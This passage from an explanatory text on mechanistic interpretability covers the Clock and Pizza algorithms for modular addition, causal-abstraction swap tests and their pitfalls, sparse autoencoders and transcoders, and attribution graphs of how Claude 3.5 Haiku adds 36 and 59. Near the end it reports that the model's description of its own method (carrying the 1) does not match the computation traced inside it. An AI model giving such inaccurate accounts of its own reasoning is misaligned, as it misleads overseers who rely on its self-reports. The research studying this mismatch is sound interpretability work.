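which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, that distance is zero. The midpoints for 3 and 9 and for 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are different, so every candidate scores zero and the method has no answer.

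### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Both networks reached perfect accuracy, and the embeddings of both formed almost perfect circles, so anyone who examined only the embeddings would have thought the networks worked the same way.

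One of their tests measures how nudging each embedding changes a candidate answer's score. In the Pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same nudge to either one has the same effect, whereas in the Clock, the effect of nudging a depends on where b is. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine between the directions in which a nudge to each embedding raises the score fastest. It was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one. In a pure Clock, this cosine is cos(A − B), which averages 0 over all pairs, so the ordinary network differed somewhat from a pure Clock.

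The other test uses the Pizza's dependence on distance. It measures how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs of numbers with the same difference, and divides that by how much the score varies over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference between the numbers determines the score, as in the Pizza, and higher if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

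They also fitted the two formulas to the scores of the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The formulas overlap, so the second figure isn't evidence that the network is partly a Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculated that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in scores generated by the other method.

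To see what leads to each method, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention became Pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention became Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to become Clocks, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. After several tries, the researchers also got a network with 1,024 units and fully ordinary attention that counted as a Pizza on both measures.

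These results apply only to the networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were about a third of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

### Coping with opposite numbers

With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network's main protection is to use several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined had three main circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, such as 0 and 26, the midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre on the first circle, but 0.53 away on the second and 0.34 on the third. The network adds up the scores from all three, so the second and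 third circles determine the answer. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy dropped to 33 per cent overall and to zero for certain differences. The ordinary network's accuracy with only one circle did not depend on the difference.

The Pizza network also had three companion circles, on which every angle is twice what it is on a main circle. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle therefore land on the same spot on the companion. On the 12-hour dial, 3 and 9 both land at 180°, so their midpoint is also there, at full distance from the centre. The network uses this circle with its sign reversed, which turns 180° into 0° and gives the right answer, 12. For 2 and 8, the shared spot is at 120°, and reversing it gives 300°, which is 10. The companion gives wrong answers for numbers that are close together, so it can only supplement the main circle. In one network early in training,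 removing a companion circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. In the finished Pizza network, removing all three lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the penalty on large weights gradually shrinks the companions once the main circles work well.

### The case for one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

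A prime modulus can't be split up in this way, but circles with different spacings do a similar job. Suppose a network with the circles k = 17, 3 and 44 scores an answer that is 7 too high. On the first circle, that answer is right next to the correct one and scores 0.99 out of 1. On the other two it scores −0.62 and 0.19, for a total of 0.56, against 3 for the correct answer. Each circle narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood, and only one number is in all three neighbourhoods.

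McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number did grow this way in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They compared the shared method to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for exploring a graph, which programmers can write with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

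That much is compatible with Zhong and colleagues, who had also found that networks combine circles. The disagreement is about how a network adds on a single circle. In every architecture McCracken and colleagues tried, the total input to a first-layer unit, before the ReLU, was close to cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts for that unit. This sum contains no product of the kind the Clock needs. Replacing the first-layer units with these fitted formulas left accuracy at 100 per cent in most of their training settings.

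### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, worked out what follows from that formula. If a unit's two shifts are equal, its input is

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = (cos A + cos B)·cos φ − (sin A + sin B)·sin φ.

The terms in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so a layer of such units receives only the midpoint. Its inputs form a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts differ from unit to unit, the layer receives both points separately, and its inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The inputs do not form the single circle of summed angles that a Clock would produce in either case.

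They then downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and applied PCA to the units belonging to one circle. Both networks gave a disc, and the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. A pattern can explain most of the variance without being what the network uses, as the network with an easy and a hard rule showed, but the earlier replacement test makes it unlikely that the computation relied on a hidden product. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports something similar in a different transformer, which learned to look up the values of variables and add them. The layer that does the addition receives, in effect, the sum of the two numbers' vectors.

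The doughnut also explains why the ordinary network looked like a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, so each unit has separate weights for each number and can easily have different shifts for the two. These networks have no attention, yet they had low gradient symmetry, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of multiplication. Their scores also hardly depended on the distance between the numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a Clock. Evidently a network can produce both results without explicitly multiplying the embeddings.

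The ReLU multiplies indirectly, in the same way as squaring, which is easier to follow. The square of u + v contains the product 2uv. If u = cos(A + φ) and v = cos(B + ψ), then 2uv is cos(A + B + φ + ψ) plus a term that depends on the difference A − B. If the unit's outgoing weight for candidate c is cos(C + φ + ψ), then averaging over many units with different shifts cancels everything except a multiple of cos(A + B − C), which is the Clock's score. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with ReLU units and independent random shifts, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. Such a network doesn't fail on opposite numbers. For example, a unit with shifts of 0° and 90° receives 1 for 3 and 9 on the dial but 1.37 for 2 and 8, so its input differs between the two pairs.

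So Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues seem right that the usual tests don't detect the Clock's distinctive step, and that trained networks rarely perform it before the first ReLU. The transformers with ordinary attention did perform it in part. A few of their units also carried a term in A + B, which suggests that attention provides a weak form of multiplication.

Their stronger conclusion, that fixed and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm, is less secure. They trained 703 networks of each kind and compared the distributions of several measurements, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the position of each unit's strongest response, fixed and ordinary attention were 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the networks that lay the embeddings side by side. But for gradient symmetry, fixed and ordinary attention were 0.78 apart, more than half the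 1.35 between networks that add the embeddings and those that lay them side by side. The training also used a much smaller penalty on large weights than Zhong and colleagues did, which may affect how often each pattern appears.

### What would make them the same

Zhong and colleagues explicitly identify the Pizza by its pattern of scores, not by the circuit that produces the scores. By that standard, the two networks they compared are still different even though the Clock network has been found to contain a disc. But the disc undermines their account of how the Clock network computes its scores.

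McCracken and colleagues count two networks as using the same algorithm if both fit the same template, in which a few circles each narrow down the answer. The template is general enough to cover the Clock, the Pizza and the doughnut, and networks that fit it can have "very different" circuits.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks are all ways of computing one map from the doughnut to the circle of answers, and note that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut. But that map is the pair of identities the Clock uses, and any network that adds correctly on a circle has to approximate it. The informative part is how a network computes the map, and flattening the doughnut loses information. With only one disc, a network can't distinguish 3 + 9 from 2 + 8, but with a doughnut it can.

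Researchers still use the older distinction. Sager and colleagues count the Pizza as a separate algorithm and reserve "circuit" for how a network spreads an algorithm over its units. They trained networks on addition mod 31, varying only the procedure that updates the weights. One version spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 units and another over 254, but both used circles and neither was a Pizza. The score for the correct answer hardly depended on the distance between the numbers (0.98 or more on the measure where the Pizza scored 0.17). But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, so the doughnut account predicts the same result, and the experiment can't show which account describes transformers better.

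Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a general definition under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They found that this definition gives absurd results unless researchers first fix the level of detail, so researchers can't say whether two networks work in the same way until they choose a level.

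They also showed that two methods can be partly the same. They hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each transformer and measured how hard it was to tell one transformer's variants from another's by their activations, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Pairs of sorting transformers averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting transformer averaged 0.01.

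Their tests did not include modular addition, but the Clock, the Pizza and the doughnut seem to form a similar family, closer to one another than to a method without circles. The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. The template is enough to estimate how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. But to predict which sums the network will get wrong after pruning to a single circle, one needs to know whether that circle feeds a disc or a doughnut.

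## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was hard to settle partly because each group chose its own measurements. Researchers can test a proposed algorithm more generally by writing it as a series of steps, changing an intermediate value, and checking whether the corresponding change inside the network has the same effect on the output. If the effects match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

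The standard example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. It presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that generalizes to new objects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the task in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), representing each object as a random vector. The network made no errors, even on objects that were not in its training data.

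The obvious algorithm computes two yes-or-no values, L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), and answers yes if L and R are equal. Another algorithm stores the first object and makes every comparison in one final step. Both always give the right answer, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one the network resembles.

### One swap in full

The test is easiest to follow in a hand-built network, similar to one in the 2025 philosophical paper by Geiger and colleagues. The objects are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Two hidden units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), which add up to d1, the absolute difference between the objects in the first pair. Two more units do the same for the second pair, giving d2. The rest of the network computes the score |d1 − d2| − 0.99·(d1 + d2) and answers yes if the score is 0 or less.

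The proposal is that the first two units stand for L, which is yes when they are equal, and the other two stand for R. We test this by using activation patching to copy the first two units' activations from a run on input A into a run on input B.

| Run | Units for L | Units for R | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 4, 7, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 0.05 | no |
| B: 3, 8, 6, 6 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0.05 | no |
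| B with L from A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, L is yes for A, and R is yes for B. With both values set to yes, the algorithm outputs yes, and so does the network. The example is informative because neither A nor B produces a yes by itself. Copying all four units would have reproduced A's output.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs, swapping L, R or both, and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

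accuracy = (swaps after which the network's answer is the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tried).

A perfect causal abstraction scores 1, but swapping units that do nothing can still score about 0.5. If L is yes for half of the inputs, half of all swaps of L replace its value with the same value, so the right answer doesn't change. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the measure relative to a probability distribution over swaps, so a score means little unless the reader knows which swaps the researchers tried.

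### Learning where to swap

In a trained network, L will probably not have its own units. Geiger and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its hidden units, h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2, are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs yes if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs.

If h1 stands for x1, copying h1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should produce a yes, because both values would then be 1. But h1 is 0.60 in the first run and h2 is 0.94 in the second, and their sum is only 1.54, so the answer is no. The swap fails because each unit carries a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. Copying the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run and rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60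 and h2 = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is yes.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by gradient descent, in a method called distributed alignment search. They choose a layer and the number of directions that each value may occupy. If the columns of a matrix P are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, a swap replaces B's activations h_B with

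h_B + P·Pᵀ·(h_A − h_B).

This replaces B's activations along the chosen directions with A's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts P to make the network's answer after each swap match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

For a network with 16 units in each layer and eight directions for each value, the scores were as follows.

| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
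|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| L only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The algorithm with L and R fits the first layer perfectly. A search through groups of whole units, without rotation, reached only 0.60, and the units closest to the learned directions scored 0.73. The good score for L alone isn't evidence for a rival algorithm, since a network that computes both L and R also computes L. Scores are low in later layers presumably because the network has already begun to combine the two values there.

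These are the best of three runs, scored on the same swaps that trained the rotation, so the search might score well on any network. To check, Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights. With small hidden layers, it did no better than chance. With hidden layers many times larger than the input, the score rose because there were more accidental patterns to exploit. The network of 16 units passes this check, but a language model has thousands of units in each layer.

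### When the mapping does the computing

A rotation is a simple kind of mapping between activations and the values in an algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping, which is far too permissive.

A network based on a circuit in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues computes the final answer in one step and stores it in a unit u2. Another unit, u1, records whether the first pair matches, but the output is a copy of u2, so u1 has no effect on it, like the useless unit in the first toy network. Suppose the mapping sets L equal to u1, and sets R to 1 if u1 and u2 are equal and 0 otherwise. For input B above, u1 = 0 and u2 = 0, so L = 0 and R = 1. Inserting L = 1 from input A changes the pair (L, R) to (1, 1). Converting this pair back into activations sets u1 = 1 and, because L and R are now equal, u2 = 1. The network then outputs yes, as predicted.

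Every other swap works too, though nothing in the network ever compares L with R. The mapping makes the comparison on the way back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is general. If a network solves a task, some mapping will make it match any algorithm for that task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
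- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.

These conditions are weak. Real networks seem to meet them at least approximately, and the paper proves that transformers with random initial weights meet the second, ignoring rounding.

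In their experiments, they replaced the rotation with a more flexible mapping, a small reversible neural network. This removed the decline in later layers on the four-object task, so the rotation's apparent success in locating L and R in the first layer depended on the choice of mapping. Untrained networks, which can't do the task at all, scored above 80 per cent. For language models completing the sentences about Mary and John, the proposed algorithm worked out which of two orders the names came in. The flexible mapping scored 100 per cent on models with random weights.

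A linear mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables may miss information that the network stores in some other way, while an unrestricted mapping will find any algorithm in any network. Researchers had the same argument about how flexible a probe should be, and nobody found a principled limit. Restricting the mapping to rotations is reasonable for language models, in which Geiger and colleagues knew of no intermediate value that was stored non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do store some information non-linearly, so the assumption of linearity can be wrong.

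The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on others. The algorithm that stores the first object never scored much above 50 per cent, even with the flexible mapping, and the researchers attributed this to the mapping's limited capacity. The mapping also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

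### Swaps through an idle pathway

Interventions on rotated directions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The input reaches the output only through h3, because the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2, which would affect the output, is always 0.

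Suppose a researcher swaps the component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run. The activations are (5, 0, 5) for x = 5 and (1, 0, 1) for x = 1. The runs differ by 4 in h1, and the swap divides this difference equally between h1 and h2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had transferred x. But the swap produced this output by using a difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to activate h2, which is normally inactive.

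Large models have many dimensions that later weights ignore. In GPT-2 Small, each layer of 3,072 ordinary units passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one of these layers to carry the order of the names in the Mary and John sentences, then swapped it between sentences that differed only in that order. This removed 46.7 per cent of the correct name's lead over the wrong one, whereas swapping the entire layer increased the lead by 8 per cent. When they deleted the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the effect shrank to 13.5 per cent. The same deletion had much less effect on a direction in the model's main running state, which adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. That direction removed 140.7 per cent of the lead, enough to reverse it, and still removed 127.5 per cent after the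 deletion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the method, which they had helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the deletion test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, for example, h3 is the right place to swap, but deleting the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

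That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. If we stretch it back to length 1, the swap gives 5 again, but so does the same test on the misleading direction. Without stretching, both directions fail. So the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network at either length, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion better than their own calculation does. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

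Wu and colleagues also objected that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, so the search had failed by the usual accuracy measure. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the change in the model's lead, the margin by which it favours one name over the other, because several components often contribute to the same task. Three components that each removed half the lead would together change the answer. Both arguments are reasonable, but the accuracy measure would not have exposed a misleading direction with a stronger effect.

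### Checking a part against the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes swapping the entire layer, which needs no training, as the standard of comparison for every learned swap. For small changes, the effects of swapping separate directions add up to the effect of swapping everything. Suppose that two runs differ by 3 in one direction and by 2 in another, and that the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the first direction alone raises the output by 3, but swapping everything raises it by only 1, because swapping the second direction lowers it by 2.

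The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so it favours such parts. On CausalGym, a set of grammatical tests, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that it isolates the right value. Some excess is probably harmless, since even the good direction in GPT-2 removed 140.7 per cent of the lead, against 123.6 per cent for the full state. But a strong effect from a direction where the full state has none needs another explanation, and the comparison can't settle whether the effect is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, reflects a real but hidden piece of causal structure.

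Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a version of the problem can arise without an idle unit. If one direction separates the inputs and another, unrelated direction controls the output, a linear mapping can tie the two together. They chose a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Using a rotation plus a free linear mapping of only two dimensions, they found swaps in the language model Pythia 1B through which the subject's gender strongly influenced the verb. The swaps also worked on sentences they held back from training, so success on new examples of the same kind isn't sufficient evidence either.

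A plausible rule can go wrong in the same way. For two-digit sums, the researchers looked for the value that records whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91, so inserting the no-carry value from 18 and 11 should change the answer to 81. The learned swap could do this in Llama 3.1 8B. But deleting the two directions it relied on lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1. The model evidently doesn't need the two directions to add, though other parts may have compensated. In a plot of the two directions for a genuine rule, that a plural subject takes a plural verb, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its own verb. For the spurious rules, all the inputs lay in a neutral zone, and only the swap moved them out of it.

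### Several copies of one value

Swaps can also fail for an algorithm that the network does carry out. Suppose the hand-built network had a duplicate of the two units for L, and later units used whichever pair showed the larger difference. If the original input were a mismatch, swapping a match into one pair would change nothing, because the other pair would still show a mismatch. Swapping a mismatch into one pair would work, so if L is yes for half of the inputs, a quarter of all swaps would fail. That pair would score about 0.75 instead of 1, although the network computes L and uses it. Swapping both pairs together would give the right answers.

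A test can also fail because several parts of the network share a value. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's attention heads. In the layer where the signal was clearest, swapping along a learned direction in any single head never produced the predicted answer. The two heads that earlier research had singled out scored below 20 per cent together, and the score kept rising as the researchers added the other heads. A negative result for one component is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the value, and a negative result for a layer may mean only that the value is spread over several layers.

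### What an algorithm should predict

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues accept most of the triviality theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted mappings and are willing to let that class be unlimited. A network then implements, in a thin sense, every algorithm that the theorem matches it with, because the mapping lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that some of these true statements about implementation explain nothing.

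On this account, an explanation should also help predict what happens on untried inputs or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds at the four-object task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the pairs separately and then compares the results, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction depends on arrows producing the same internal value for "these two match" as faces did. A mapping contrived to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that.

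Researchers should therefore choose between linear and other mappings by testing which predict new behaviour better. The failure on unseen names shows how this test can expose an empty match. Wu and colleagues' *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model, and reported an accuracy of around 85 per cent even on inputs unlike those in training. That result is much harder to attribute to the mapping alone. But this defence provides no way to tell in advance how different the new inputs must be, and the gender rule passed on new sentences because they were not very different from the original ones.

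### Mattering and doing

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the operation it performs. To establish the role, they advise researchers to state the operation first and then derive what should change downstream, when it should change, and what should stay the same.

In the hand-built network, setting the two units for L to zero makes the answer wrong whenever the first pair differs. This shows that the units matter, but not whether they stand for a match in the first pair or simply push the answer towards yes or no. Swaps can distinguish the two. Inserting "the first pair matches" into the run on (3, 8, 6, 6) changed the answer from no to yes. Inserting it into a run on (3, 8, 6, 1), where neither pair matches, changes the answer from yes to no. Units that simply favoured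 one answer could not cause both changes. The activations for the second pair should stay the same both times.

Even when swaps score perfectly, the swapped value may not play the role the algorithm gives it. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper also tested BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the proposed algorithm had an intermediate value for whether the first word implies the second. Swaps of that value scored 1.00. But its directions could be split into one set for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. This suggests that the directions mostly held the two words themselves, which later layers might still have to compare. The same split on L in the four-object network scored 0.51, about chance, so the first layer there seems to work out whether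 the objects match rather than merely passing them on.

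## How a language model adds 36 and 59

Swap tests can confirm or reject a proposed algorithm, but nobody has proposed one for most of what a large language model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for algorithms by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, gets from a prompt to its answer. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum, separately finds its last digit, and combines the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

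To trace the steps of a model's computation, researchers need to decide what the steps connect. Single units are a poor choice because most of them respond to several unrelated things.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One likely reason for the mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit. An activation vector x is then a sum

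x = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm,

where the f's are the directions, the a's measure how strongly each feature is present, and m is much larger than the number of units.

For example, two units can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can read a feature by taking the dot product of x with the feature's direction and ignoring negative results. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the later units read all three features correctly. If the first two are both present with strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half their strength. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as few features are present at once.

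Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions from recorded activations. They compute

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec,

where each entry of z is the strength of one feature and each column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, λ times the sum of the entries of z, penalises using many features. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that has 2,304 dimensions.

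A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. On the prompt 36 + 59 it might list "a number ending in 6" and "a number ending in 9", and later "a sum ending in 5", but it would not show how the network computes the third from the first two.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In each layer of a transformer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) comes after attention and processes each position in the text separately. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to trace circuits, because features from sparse autoencoders are hard to trace through an MLP when each one typically combines many neurons with their own nonlinearities. A transcoder feature has weights that determine what activates it and what it adds to later layers, so it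 has something like a projective field.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that the Haiku study used, a cross-layer transcoder. The features of layer ℓ read the model's running state x^ℓ, and each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ)·a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ)·a^ℓ

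JumpReLU outputs its input if it is above a learned threshold and 0 otherwise, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. As with the autoencoder, training rewards accurate predictions and penalises using many features.

For one prompt at a time, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values from the actual run, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

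A(s→t) = a_s·w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of all direct routes between them. Adding up the links into t gives its activation before the threshold. Suppose "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for "6 + 9", while "ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. The links are 2 and 3, for a total of 5. If the threshold is 4, the "6 + 9" feature comes on, but it would stay off if either input were missing.

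The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token (a word or piece of a word) on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The researchers add the missing part to the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. With these corrections, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. A smaller 18-layer model gives an idea of how well features do alone. Its transcoder had 10 million features and an error of 11.5 per cent. When the features replaced the MLPs without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. (The prompts were ones that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

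Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Those graphs are also simplified. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group similar features by hand. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

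### Two routes to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes, with some features of intermediate precision between them.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Both numbers | "something near 36 plus something near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Sum | "near 92" | "ends in 5" |

One route estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that its last digit is 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can therefore be off by 3 without changing the answer.

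The middle stage works like an entry in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs it. Suppose a single unit added a contribution from each number's last digit, and the total passed the threshold for turning the unit on for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Together, 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so their combined total is the same and at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The unit would then come on for a sum ending in 4 or 6. A general "ends in 5" feature therefore can't be computed directly from the separate digits, and the model first needs features for particular pairs of digits.

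To check the graph, the researchers set each group of features in the model to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit route intact, which is better evidence that the two routes are separate, at least in this sum.

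The model also uses the table entry outside arithmetic prompts. The "6 + 9" feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain if the feature only recognises sums that appeared in the training data.

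### What the model wrote about its method

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before.

The reply is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9. But the other route handles 36 and 59 as whole quantities, and "near 92" already includes the effect of the carry. The graph leaves out some of the computation, though, so the model may still carry in a missing part. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the circuits that add independently of those explanations, and nothing in ordinary training would have made the two agree.

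### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two other studies of addition in language models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and fitted the activation for a number a with

h(a) = C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

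where C is a matrix fitted to the data. The first term is a straight line, and each pair of cosine and sine is a circle, so together they form a kind of helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 100 tracks the position between 0 and 99.

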